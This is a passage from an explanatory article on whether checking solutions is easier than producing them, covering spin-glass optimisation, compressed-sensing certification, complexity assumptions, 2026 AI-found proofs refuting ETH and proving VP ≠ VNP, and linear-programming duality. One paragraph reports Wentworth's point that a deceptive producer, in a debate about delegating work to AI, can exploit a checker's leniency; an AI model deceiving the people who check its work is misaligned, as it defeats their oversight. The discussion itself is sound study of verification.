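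This method fails when projects are indivisible. Suppose three cities have €10 million each, and any number of identical projects are available, each costing €20 million and worth €30 million. If the cities could fund fractions of projects, they could fund one and a half, worth €45 million, and take €15 million each. Any two cities would then receive €30 million, which is all they could earn without the third. If projects must be whole, the three cities can fund only one, worth €30 million. Any two cities could still earn that much alone, so a stable division would have to give every pair at least €30 million. That would require €45 million in total, so no stable division exists.

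*Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın, 2026) studies games of this kind in which players may also split into several groups. A stable arrangement is trivial to produce, since every player can stay alone. Finding the most valuable one is much harder, because computing what a single group can earn is NP-hard and certifying stability can involve exponentially many groups. The paper's algorithm reduces this work by searching for the group with the strongest objection and computing group values only as needed. It proved optimality for games with up to 16 players. With 30 players, it came within 1% of a proven bound after computing 766 of about a billion group values.

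### A near-optimal solution without a proof

The hardness results so far concern the worst case. For some problems, checking seems harder than producing even on typical random instances.

Suppose every pair among n people has a random compatibility score, which may be negative, and the task is to split the people into two teams. The split gains the score of each pair on the same team and loses the score of each pair on opposite teams. Physicists call this the *Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* and use it to study disordered magnets. In symbols, the problem is to

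maximise (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, where every σᵢ is 1 or −1.

The matrix W is symmetric, and its off-diagonal entries are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For large n, the best value is almost always close to 1.526. (Many papers halve the sum and give 0.763.)

A simple way to find a split is to compute the eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue and take the sign of each entry. This gives a value of about 1.273. *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that gets within any fixed percentage of the best value, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. It starts with every person undecided, at 0, and moves them towards 1 or −1 in many small steps. Each step multiplies the matrix by a vector computed from the earlier steps. For a fixed accuracy, the running time is proportional to n², the number of entries in the matrix.

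Proving that no split is much better is harder. The largest eigenvalue is an upper bound on the value of every split, but for large n it is about 2. A split with a value of 1.52 is nearly the best possible, yet this bound proves only that it has at least 76% of the best value.

*Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) gives evidence that no fast algorithm can do better. A certifier in this paper takes the matrix and outputs an upper bound that must be correct for *every* matrix but tight only for typical ones. Someone who draws the matrix at random knows that the optimum is almost certainly near 1.526, but a certifier's bound can't depend on this because somebody may have tampered with the matrix.

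The argument involves altering a random matrix by keeping its eigenvalues and rotating the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues so that they line up with a secret split. The secret split then has a value close to 2. An algorithm that certifies a bound noticeably below 2 for typical random matrices cannot certify it for the altered ones, because the bound would be false for them, so its output can be used to tell the two kinds apart. If no fast algorithm can tell them apart, then no fast algorithm can certify such a bound.

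This also limits the approach that worked for Max-Cut, where a semidefinite program gave both a good cut and an upper bound. Any such relaxation produces an upper bound, so if Bandeira and colleagues are right, no fast relaxation can give a bound noticeably below 2, and rounding a relaxation's solution is unlikely to find the best split. Montanari's algorithm avoids the problem because it doesn't produce a bound.

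Random Max-3SAT shows the same pattern. When clauses vastly outnumber variables, no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of them, so a random assignment, which satisfies about 7/8, is almost optimal. Yet Bandeira and colleagues cite evidence that it is hard to certify even that no assignment satisfies every clause, unless the number of clauses is well above n^1.5, where n is the number of variables (a million clauses for 10,000 variables).

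### What the two results rest on

Montanari's theorem assumed *full replica symmetry breaking*, which roughly means that the similarity between two good splits drawn at random can take any value in an interval, with no gaps. Physicists see gaps as a sign of hardness, because good solutions then fall into separate clusters that an algorithm moving in small steps may be unable to reach.

*Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) proves the assumption by contradiction. If there were a gap, a certain function would have to average exactly 1 across it and be at most 1 at both ends. But the function could only fall and then rise across the gap, so it would stay below 1 in between and its average would be below 1. The theorem covers the model at positive temperatures, where worse splits also have some weight. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (Chen, 2026), whose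 proofs ChatGPT 5.6 generated, extends it to zero temperature, where only the best splits count.

The algorithm has also improved. Montanari's theorem doesn't bound how fast the running time grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, and a later analysis gave a bound exponential in 1/ε⁴. In *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model*, Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) reduce the running time to a constant times n²/ε, once n exceeds roughly 1/ε². This excludes the time to solve an equation that is the same for every matrix.

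The evidence about certification has weakened. Bandeira and colleagues showed that no *low-degree polynomial* in the data can tell random instances from tampered ones in a closely related detection problem. Such polynomials include many natural statistics, such as the number of triangles in a network. Samuel Hopkins had conjectured in 2018 that, under certain conditions, every fast algorithm fails if low-degree polynomials do. One condition is that the distinction must survive random noise, which *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls essential. Without this condition, Gaussian elimination is a counterexample, since it can recognise solvable systems of equations modulo 2 that low-degree polynomials can't tell from random ones.

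Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted a version of the conjecture that also covers slower algorithms. They also found a polynomial-time counterexample for rectangular tables of data, the format of the detection problem that Bandeira and colleagues used. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the standard version by constructing random networks in which every small set of links looks like independent coin tosses. A fast test can still recognise these networks, even after noise is added, by multiplying entries together and computing the rank of the resulting matrix. The construction also works for normally distributed data.

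These counterexamples contain hidden algebraic structure, and none of them gives a better bound for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure, but finding a natural condition that does so is an open problem. Other evidence of hardness doesn't depend on the conjecture. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes* (2020) proves that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of semidefinite relaxations, fails at this certification task. The thesis *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) also presents the proof. This result rules out only one family of algorithms, and that family also fails on equations modulo 2, where Gaussian elimination succeeds. It is still reasonable to expect that certifying a bound below 2 is hard, but the evidence for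 this now rests more on the failure of known methods than on a general principle.

### Matrices that almost always work

Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, provided that most entries are zero. It works if the measurement matrix has the *restricted isometry property*. A matrix A with M rows and N columns has this property for sparsity s and error δ if

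(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most s nonzero entries. In words, the matrix roughly preserves the length of every sparse signal.

An M × N matrix has the restricted isometry property of order s if it preserves the squared length of every vector with at most s nonzero entries to within a factor of 1 ± δ. Filling the matrix with independent normal random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/M produces this property with high probability, for fixed δ and s up to about M/log N. Checking it directly means considering every choice of s columns. With 1,000 columns and s = 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ choices.

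*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that certification is hard once s is well above √M, for typical random matrices as well as in the worst case. With 10,000 rows and 100,000 columns, and ignoring constant factors, random matrices have the property for s up to about 870, but certifying it seems to become hard above 100. The paper's analysis uses the low-degree method, so Mao's counterexample weakens it too.

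### Programs that halt

The gap between producing and checking is widest for programs that halt, which are trivial to write but which no algorithm can recognise in every case. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth uses this example to argue against the intuition that checking is generally easier, which he thinks people get from problems in NP. He suspects that everyday experience is biased in a similar way, because people find it easiest to outsource tasks whose results are easy to check.

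Several replies object that the comparison is unfair because the producer has to supply only one program and may choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle every program. One reply says that a symmetrical production task would be to generate *all* the programs that halt, which is also impossible. Another gives the example of making a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. The producer can make a 12-inch pile, but a checker who receives one of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments. In practice, the checker would ask for a taller pile.

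Wentworth answered that a deceptive producer can exploit this. The debate was partly about whether people can safely delegate work to AI, but the proposed remedies, asking again and demanding an explanation, apply to any task where the producer has some freedom.

The second remedy, in which the producer supplies a proof with the answer, works well for programs that halt. A complete record of a program's run proves that it halts, although no algorithm can bound in advance how long the record will be. In other cases, the proof is short. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a given number is the product of exactly two primes without factoring it. The producer can supply the primes as proof.

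More generally, a producer with a fast method that *always* works can hand over a record of the method's steps, including the results of any coin tosses, and the checker can repeat them. This doesn't contradict the certificate lemma, because the lemma concerns certificates for every good solution, while the record covers only solutions the method produces.

For dividing goods, the checker can insist that each item go to someone who values it most. A more flexible rule lets the producer multiply each agent's values by a positive weight before comparing them, and the weights then serve as the certificate. But some Pareto-optimal allocations have no such certificate. In the first example, suppose agent 1 holds a and b and agent 2 holds c, so that they have 8 and 2. No other allocation helps one without hurting the other, but for any choice of weights, either the allocation worth 6 and 5 or the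 one worth 11 and 0 has a higher weighted total. A checker who requires weights would therefore reject this Pareto-optimal allocation and ask for another. That does no harm if nobody owns the goods yet, but if the agents already own them and want to know whether a trade could help, a different allocation doesn't answer their question.

The same is true of the power network. The towns can accept Bird's division after checking that it follows from a cheapest network. But A, which pays 10 of the 17 million under that division, might propose paying 7, with the others paying 5 each. This is also stable, which is easy to confirm for three towns. If there were 40 towns, insisting on an explanation for any proposed division could force them to accept Bird's merely because it is the one they can check.

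For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, asking the producer for a different split seems to help little. Many splits are near-optimal, but the matrix is fixed, and a proof that any of them is near-optimal has to rule out much better splits. A record of the algorithm's steps doesn't rule them out, because the algorithm is guaranteed to succeed only on typical matrices. The evidence from Bandeira and colleagues concerns bounds that a fast algorithm can compute, so a producer with unlimited time might still be able to supply a short proof.

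With measurement matrices, the producer can also choose the instance. *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) defines a certifier as an algorithm that never passes a bad matrix and passes at least about two-thirds of random ones. Given such a certifier, the checker could keep asking for new random matrices until one passed, which would take about one and a half attempts on average. But nobody has a fast certifier for s far above √M. Matrices constructed without randomness, which would come with an explanation of why they are good, don't help much either, since Ding and colleagues note that most attempts to construct them have failed in the same range.

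A dishonest producer could also draw many random matrices and submit a rare bad one, and a list of the coin tosses wouldn't reveal this. A user who doesn't trust the producer can toss the coins herself. She still has no proof that her matrix works, but she knows the chance of failure is small.

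## The complexity assumptions and which of them still stand

Every claim so far that no fast verifier exists depends on an unproved assumption, except those that follow from the hierarchy theorems. The assumption needed depends on what the verifier has to check and how much help it gets.

### The weakest assumption for each claim

A polynomial-time program can check whether a 98-kilometre round is the shortest if and only if P = NP. P ≠ NP is therefore the weakest assumption that rules out a fast unaided verifier for this check. By the certificate lemma and its converse, NP ≠ coNP is the weakest assumption that rules out short certificates.

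The clerk might accept a program that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong. BPP is the class of yes/no questions that such a program can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Running the program 400 times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of error to less than one in a billion. A fast randomised check that a round is a shortest one exists if and only if NP is contained in BPP.

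| Check | To rule out a fast unaided verifier | To rule out a fast randomised verifier | To rule out short certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this round the shortest? (coNP-complete) | P ≠ NP | NP not inside BPP | NP ≠ coNP |
| Is this the shortest plan for a robot that doesn't know where it starts? (Π₂P-complete) | P ≠ NP | NP not inside BPP | NP ≠ coNP |
| Does this plan succeed more than half the time? (PP-complete) | P ≠ PP | PP ≠ BPP | PP ≠ NP |
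| Is this plan the cheapest, with costs in binary? (PSPACE-complete) | P ≠ PSPACE | PSPACE ≠ BPP | PSPACE ≠ NP |

Showing that the robot's plan is hard to check takes no stronger assumptions than showing it for the round, although the plan's check is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, a fast program can tell whether a given round stays within 100 kilometres whichever ten roads close. Whether any round passes that check is then an NP question, so a fast program can answer it too. Repeating this step shows that the whole hierarchy would equal P.

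If we assume only that NP = coNP, every round that survives all the closures has a short certificate showing that it does. The round and its certificate together certify the answer to the full question, so the whole hierarchy equals NP. The hierarchy *collapses* when all its levels from some point on are equal.

The assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse matters when the clerk has a perfect solver for NP problems. In the example where a leader removes 5 people from a network so that no clique of 10 remains, the clerk can check a given choice with one call to the solver. But deciding whether a good choice exists is Σ₂P-complete, so if the hierarchy does not collapse, no fast program can always find one, even with the solver. For the robot, the clerk can confirm with one call that the plan works from every start. But under the same assumption, no fast method can confirm in general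 that no shorter plan works, even with both the solver and a short certificate.

If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, then NP ≠ coNP and NP is not contained in BPP. Either of these implies P ≠ NP. The first does so because swapping "yes" and "no" answers never takes a problem out of P. Nobody has proved any of the reverse implications, or shown that NP ≠ coNP implies that NP is not contained in BPP. Most theorists expect that P = BPP. If so, P ≠ NP is enough to rule out randomised checkers as well.

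### Why theorists believe that NP and coNP differ

A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP, so it is at least as hard to find. The evidence for NP ≠ coNP is indirect. If the two classes were equal, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of its unsatisfiability in some fixed format. Logicians have designed many such formats, and theorists have proved that several of the simpler ones require exponentially long proofs for some formulas.

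Another argument comes from problems that have short certificates for both yes and no answers. Linear programming and primality testing were known to belong to this group before anyone found polynomial-time algorithms for them. Factoring also belongs to it, but still has no known fast algorithm. No NP-complete problem has been shown to belong to it, and a single one would prove that NP = coNP.

Theorists have been wrong about a similar question before. Suppose a verifier reads a certificate once, from beginning to end, and can remember only a few street corners at a time. A route certifies that one corner can be reached from another along one-way streets. In 1987, Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently found a comparable certificate that a corner *cannot* be reached, although most theorists had expected that none existed. Their certificate establishes how many corners lie within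 one street of the start, then within two, and so on. Once the verifier knows that exactly 5,000 corners can be reached, routes to 5,000 other corners prove that the one in question isn't among them. The same method does not give NP = coNP, because it would have to list exponentially many candidates.

Writing about P ≠ NP on the Computational Complexity blog on 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow said that a fast algorithm for finding a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack doesn't seem possible to him, but that this is no proof. He does not expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime, by people or machines. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people could not settle the question even in centuries.

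### If P = NP, or only NP = coNP

If P = NP with a practical algorithm, the dispatcher could find shortest rounds, robust rounds and the best roads to close, and the clerk could check them all without help. Fortnow would welcome this because better optimisation could help cure diseases. The algorithm would also break the encryption that protects the internet, and his co-blogger Bill Gasarch doubts that civilisation would come through the transition well. Fortnow also points out that even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use.

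Some checks might stay hard even if P = NP. Nobody knows whether that would imply P = PP, so deciding exactly whether a plan succeeds in more than half of all outcomes could still take exponential time. But estimating the probability would become easy, using a method Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983. Simulation is slow when failures are rare, but if P = NP, a fast program could estimate a one-in-a-trillion failure rate to within 1% of its true value, provided that another fast program can tell which outcomes are failures. Judging a move in chess on an n × n board would remain hard, because P and EXP are different.

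If NP = coNP but P ≠ NP, finding a shortest round would remain hard, and so would checking one without a certificate. But every shortest round would have a short certificate proving that no shorter one existed. A dispatcher could use it to check a round she bought from a company she didn't trust, even though neither she nor the clerk could have found the round or the certificate. Optimal solutions would then be hard to find but easy, in principle, to check with a certificate, as solutions to NP-complete problems are if P ≠ NP. The certificates might still be too long to use in practice. As far as anyone knows, secure encryption could still be possible.

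### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time checking, but it allows an algorithm that takes n^(log n) steps. For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many to carry out but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Theorists need a stronger assumption to say how long checking takes.

For a quarter of a century, researchers used the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have at most three variables each. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps.

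On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation by one of its AI models, and its competitor Anthropic announced another within hours. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* (2026) reports that both companies' models had found their proofs on 16 October, that Lean had confirmed both, and that Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula whose clauses have at most some fixed number of variables. They take

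2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every constant c > 0, which contradicts ETH. It still grows far faster than log n, so the algorithms are nowhere near polynomial time and do not affect P ≠ NP or NP ≠ coNP.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a set of tables, and each pair of tables shares a string of bits. Multiplying the matching table entries for each setting of the shared bits, then adding the products, gives the number of satisfying assignments. With S shared bits, trying every setting takes 2^S steps. The algorithm instead rewrites the sum exactly as a set of simpler sums that are added or subtracted. It computes each simpler sum in an order that suits it, merging groups of tables, and then repeats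 the process on the merged tables.

Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables and multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2. Starting from two tables, L levels give K = 2^(2^L) tables and divide the exponent by about 2^(L/2), which is √(log₂ K). The exponent therefore falls very slowly as K grows, since halving it takes two more levels, which raise the number of tables to its fourth power.

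Majdoddin calculates how large a formula must be before the proved time bounds beat those of the best earlier algorithms. For counting solutions when there is one clause per variable, the threshold was 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses in Anthropic's original analysis. Majdoddin's improvements reduce it to about 2⁴²⁰, or 3 × 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's algorithm needs still larger formulas. One version is the same as exhaustive search below 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables, and another starts to beat the earlier algorithms at about 2^(4.4 × 10¹⁰) clauses, again with one clause per variable. Better constants alone would not make the approach practical, because Majdoddin proves that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's recursion gains anything on general 3-SAT below about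 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

### What fell and what replaces it

The refutation also disproved several related hypotheses. One was the Strong ETH, which implies that no single constant c below 1 allows k-SAT to be solved in 2^(cn) steps for every clause length k. Another was a hypothesis about Max-3SAT on formulas with few clauses. Majdoddin shows that Anthropic's recursion can count, for every j, the assignments that satisfy exactly j of the m clauses, in 2^(O(m/√log m)) steps. These counts can be used to check whether an assignment is optimal. For example, an assignment that satisfies 700 of 800 clauses is optimal exactly when the counts for 701 to 800 are all zero.

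In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L, with clauses of any size, in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. SH rules out a running time of 2^(L^0.99) but allows 2^(L/√log L), so the new algorithms do not contradict it.

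After ETH fell, several researchers suggested a "Weak ETH", which makes the same claim about 3-SAT but counts only the variables. Brunner and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to SH. Their proof has to handle formulas much longer than n, since a formula with n variables can have around n³ clauses. It does this by *sparsification*, which replaces a formula with 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) formulas that have about n^(1+Cδ) clauses each, for some constant C. The original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new formulas is.

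Suppose C were 10, and an algorithm could solve formulas of length L in 2^(L^0.9) steps. With δ = 0.01, there would be about 2^(n^0.99) formulas, each with about n^1.1 clauses. Solving one would take about 2^(n^(1.1 × 0.9)) = 2^(n^0.99) steps. Solving them all would take about 2^(2n^0.99) steps, which is fewer than 2^(n^0.995) for large n and so contradicts Weak ETH.

| Hypothesis | What it rules out | Status in early December 2026 |
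|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0 | refuted |
| Strong ETH | satisfiability in 2^(cn) steps for one c < 1 and every fixed clause length | refuted |
| The same bound for clauses of any length | satisfiability in 2^(cn) steps, times a polynomial in the number of clauses, for any c < 1 | open |
| SH, or Weak ETH | 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0 | open |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | choosing one person from each row of a k × k grid, all of whom know one another, in 2^(o(k log k)) steps | open |
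| FPT ≠ W[1] | finding a clique of k people among n in F(k) × nᶜ steps, for any computable function F and any fixed c | open |

*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) maps how these hypotheses are related. ETH has been refuted, but SH and FPT ≠ W[1], which it implied, have not. The k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Stefan Szeider proposed after the refutation, also implies FPT ≠ W[1]. It preserves some bounds that SH can't give, because SH doesn't distinguish an exponent of k from one of k log k.

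Much of the confidence in ETH came from decades of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. The refutation shows that such evidence can mislead, and SH has support of the same kind. Majdoddin provides some further evidence that the new methods will not refute SH, by proving that one natural family of algorithms similar to Anthropic's can't reach 2^(n^(1−c)) steps for any fixed c > 0. If SH fails anyway, Brunner and colleagues suggest falling back on a smaller power of L in the exponent and, if that fails too, on the claim that no algorithm takes only 2^((log L)ᶜ) steps for any fixed c.

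### How long an optimality check takes

The fallback construction turns SH into a bound on checking. It turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a 0/1 program with n + 1 variables, in which the fallback solution is optimal exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose a program could check optimality for N variables in 2^(N^0.99) steps. It would then solve 3-SAT in about 2^((n+1)^0.99) steps, contrary to Weak ETH. The argument works for every exponent below 1, so under SH:

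for every ε > 0, no unaided verifier checks the optimality of solutions to 0/1 programs with N variables in 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps.

ETH would have ruled out every checker with 2^(o(N)) steps. The loss is small, since trying all the solutions takes about 2^N steps.

Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule that gives bounds for other problems. If a polynomial-time reduction turns formulas with s variables and clauses into instances of size about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms that take 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps on instances of size N. For delivery rounds, the standard reduction produces a number of stops proportional to s, and Papadimitriou and Steiglitz's construction multiplies that number by a constant. So b = 1, and under SH, checking that a round through N stops is the shortest takes more than 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps on some instances.

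A method from 1962 finds the shortest round in roughly N² × 2^N steps, or about 400 million for 20 stops. Earlier results showed checking and finding to be equivalent only up to a polynomial, so the exponents could still have differed greatly. Under SH, the exponents for the two tasks can't differ by any fixed power of N. The bound is lower when the stops lie on a flat map and distances are straight lines, because the known reduction for finding the shortest round then has b = 2. In that case, SH rules out only algorithms that take 2^(N^(1/2−ε)) steps.

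Near-optimality and expected values have similar bounds. For some ρ > 0, SH implies that it takes more than 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas with m clauses from those where every assignment violates at least a fraction ρ of the clauses. For plans whose success depends on coin tosses, Brunner and colleagues use a counting version of SH, which SH implies. This version gives the same kind of bound for counting a formula's solutions, even when each clause has only two variables and *finding* a solution is easy. All these bounds also hold for programs that toss coins if the hypotheses do. But SH is a claim about running times, so it does not replace NP ≠ coNP in results about certificates.

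### The proof that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It is a version of P ≠ NP for *arithmetic circuits*, which compute a polynomial by a fixed series of additions and multiplications. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute, if their degree is also polynomial. VNP also contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials.

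The standard example compares two functions of a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Written out in full, either function of a 13 × 13 table has more than six billion products. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ steps, because the minus signs let most of the work cancel. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) describes a 70-page paper from Anthropic that proves no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent.

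If a square matrix has a row for each driver and a column for each van, with a 1 where the driver is licensed for the van and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent is the number of ways to give every driver a different van they are licensed for. Valiant proved that computing this number is #P-complete, so a fast program for it could also be used to check plans with random outcomes by computing their probability of success.

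The new theorem does not rule out such a program. An arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply, while an ordinary computer can also compare numbers, look at individual digits and choose its next step based on what it finds. For example, a computer can find the larger of x and y with one comparison, but an arithmetic circuit cannot compute it because no polynomial equals the larger number for all x and y. The number system also matters. If only the remainder after division by 2 counts, then +1 and −1 are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

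*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) explains that if PP contains a problem without polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then VP ≠ VNP holds for arithmetic circuits whose only built-in constants are 1 and −1. The converse is not known, so proving VP ≠ VNP would not by itself show that counting is hard.

Proofs about ordinary computation also face obstacles that seem weaker in algebra. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) describes two. The first affects arguments that would still work if every program could get instant answers to any one extra question. Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in 1975 that such arguments can't settle whether P equals NP, because one extra question makes them equal and another makes them differ. The second affects *natural proofs*, which rely on an easily tested property that most functions have and functions with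 small circuits lack. Such a test would break standard encryption, which relies on functions that have small circuits but look random. Garlík and colleagues note that nobody has equally convincing evidence of this second barrier for arithmetic circuits.

Opinions differ on how much closer the new proofs bring P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Ten days after the VP ≠ VNP papers appeared, Fortnow compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

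The algorithms that refuted ETH have also been used to prove lower bounds on the size of ordinary circuits. The method assumes, for contradiction, that small circuits can describe satisfying assignments of certain enormous formulas. A verifier could then guess such a circuit and use fast counting to confirm that it violates no clause, which would take less time than the hierarchy theorems allow. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, report that OpenAI used this method to find a problem that needs at least about m√log m gates for infinitely many input lengths m, and they extend the result to more powerful gates. This is far from a proof that P ≠ NP, which, if done through circuits, would require a problem in NP that no circuits of polynomial size can solve.

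### A single plan

None of these assumptions can show that one particular plan is impossible to check. Suppose a manager asks whether a particular route is the shortest. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" will give the right answer at once. She may not know which, but a polynomial-time algorithm only has to exist. Hardness results avoid this problem by requiring a single algorithm to be right on infinitely many instances.

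These assumptions also don't establish how hard checking is within any finite range of sizes. Even if P ≠ NP, a program might check every round of up to a million stops in a minute and slow down only beyond that. Fortnow notes that solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about if P ≠ NP. The bounds from SH also describe only how worst-case running time grows, and give no running time for 20 stops or for 20,000.

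A few theorems do give numerical lower bounds for inputs of a fixed size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that any circuit that decides the truth of every sentence of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, too many to fit in the known universe. But deciding truth in that language is far harder than any problem in NP, and because the theorem concerns all the sentences together, it does not show that any particular sentence is hard to judge.

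### Typical instances

A problem is *hard on average*, for a given way of drawing random instances, if every fast algorithm fails on a noticeable share of them. Nobody knows how to prove from P ≠ NP that NP contains such problems. In 1995 Impagliazzo described a world he called Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but every problem in NP is easy on typical instances. Hard instances would exist there but be difficult to find. Encryption would be impossible, because it requires a fast way to produce problems that are hard for everyone except the person who made them.

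Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that computing the permanent is as hard on average as in the worst case. Suppose M is any 20 × 20 table and all arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 21. To find the permanent of M, one can draw a random table R and use a program to compute the permanents of M + R, M + 2R and so on up to M + 21R. Each of these tables, taken alone, is completely random. The permanent of M + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most 20, so 21 correct values determine it, and setting t = 0 gives the permanent of M. If the program is wrong on fewer than one random table in 63, all 21 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating the procedure makes the result reliable for every M.

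Nobody has a comparable method for an NP-complete problem. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in 2003 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if there were one whose questions to the program, as in Lipton's method, don't depend on earlier answers. So even a proof that P ≠ NP might not settle whether a typical shortest round is hard to check.

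## Proofs of optimality and how long they must be

By the certificate lemma, no proof format gives every shortest delivery round a short proof of optimality unless NP = coNP. Linear programs do have short proofs of optimality, and solvers for harder problems combine these into much longer proofs.

### Prices that prove an optimum

Suppose a firm sells x tonnes of gravel and y tonnes of sand a day, earning €40 a tonne on gravel and €50 on sand. A tonne of gravel takes 2 hours to load and 1 hour to deliver, while a tonne of sand takes 1 hour to load and 2 hours to deliver. The firm has 10 hours of loading time and 11 hours of driving time, so its problem is to

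maximise 40x + 50y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 10, x + 2y ≤ 11 and x, y ≥ 0.

Selling 3 tonnes of gravel and 4 of sand earns €320. To prove that no plan earns more, multiply the loading constraint by 10 and the driving constraint by 20, then add them:

40x + 50y = 10(2x + y) + 20(x + 2y) ≤ 10 × 10 + 20 × 11 = 320.

The two multipliers act as prices, €10 for an hour of loading and €20 for an hour of driving. At these prices neither product earns more than the hours it uses are worth, so no plan can earn more than all the available hours are worth. The *dual* program is the problem of finding the prices that give the lowest such bound. By the *strong duality theorem*, if a linear program has an optimal solution, so does its dual, and the two values are equal. A set of optimal prices, one per constraint, is therefore a certificate of optimality. Checking it takes roughly one multiplication for each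 number in the constraints.

Duality also provides a proof for either answer to the yes/no version of the problem. If the firm can earn at least €300, a plan proves it, and if it can't earn €330, the prices prove that. The question therefore belongs to both NP and coNP. Manyem (2018), in *Computational Complexity, NP Completeness and Optimization Duality*, writes that this was why people in the mid-1970s expected linear programming to have a polynomial-time algorithm, before Leonid Khachiyan found one.

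Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of additions and multiplications in Khachiyan's method grows with the number of digits in the data. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. This was already true of checking a dual solution, and it is now also true for a verifier who is not given one and has to find the prices first.

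On the same day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The possible plans of a linear program form a polyhedron, and the conjecture held that a path of polynomially many edges joins any two of its corners. Its failure, which Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes, means that on some linear programs a method that walks from corner to corner needs more than polynomially many steps, whichever way it goes. The corner where it ends still has a short dual certificate. (Huiberts expects little practical effect, partly because real solvers don't keep strictly to the corners.)

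### Whole tonnes

Now suppose driving time falls to 10 hours and the firm sells only whole tonnes. The best plan is 2 tonnes of gravel and 4 of sand, which earns €280. If fractions were allowed, 3⅓ tonnes of each would earn €300, so no prices can prove a bound below €300.

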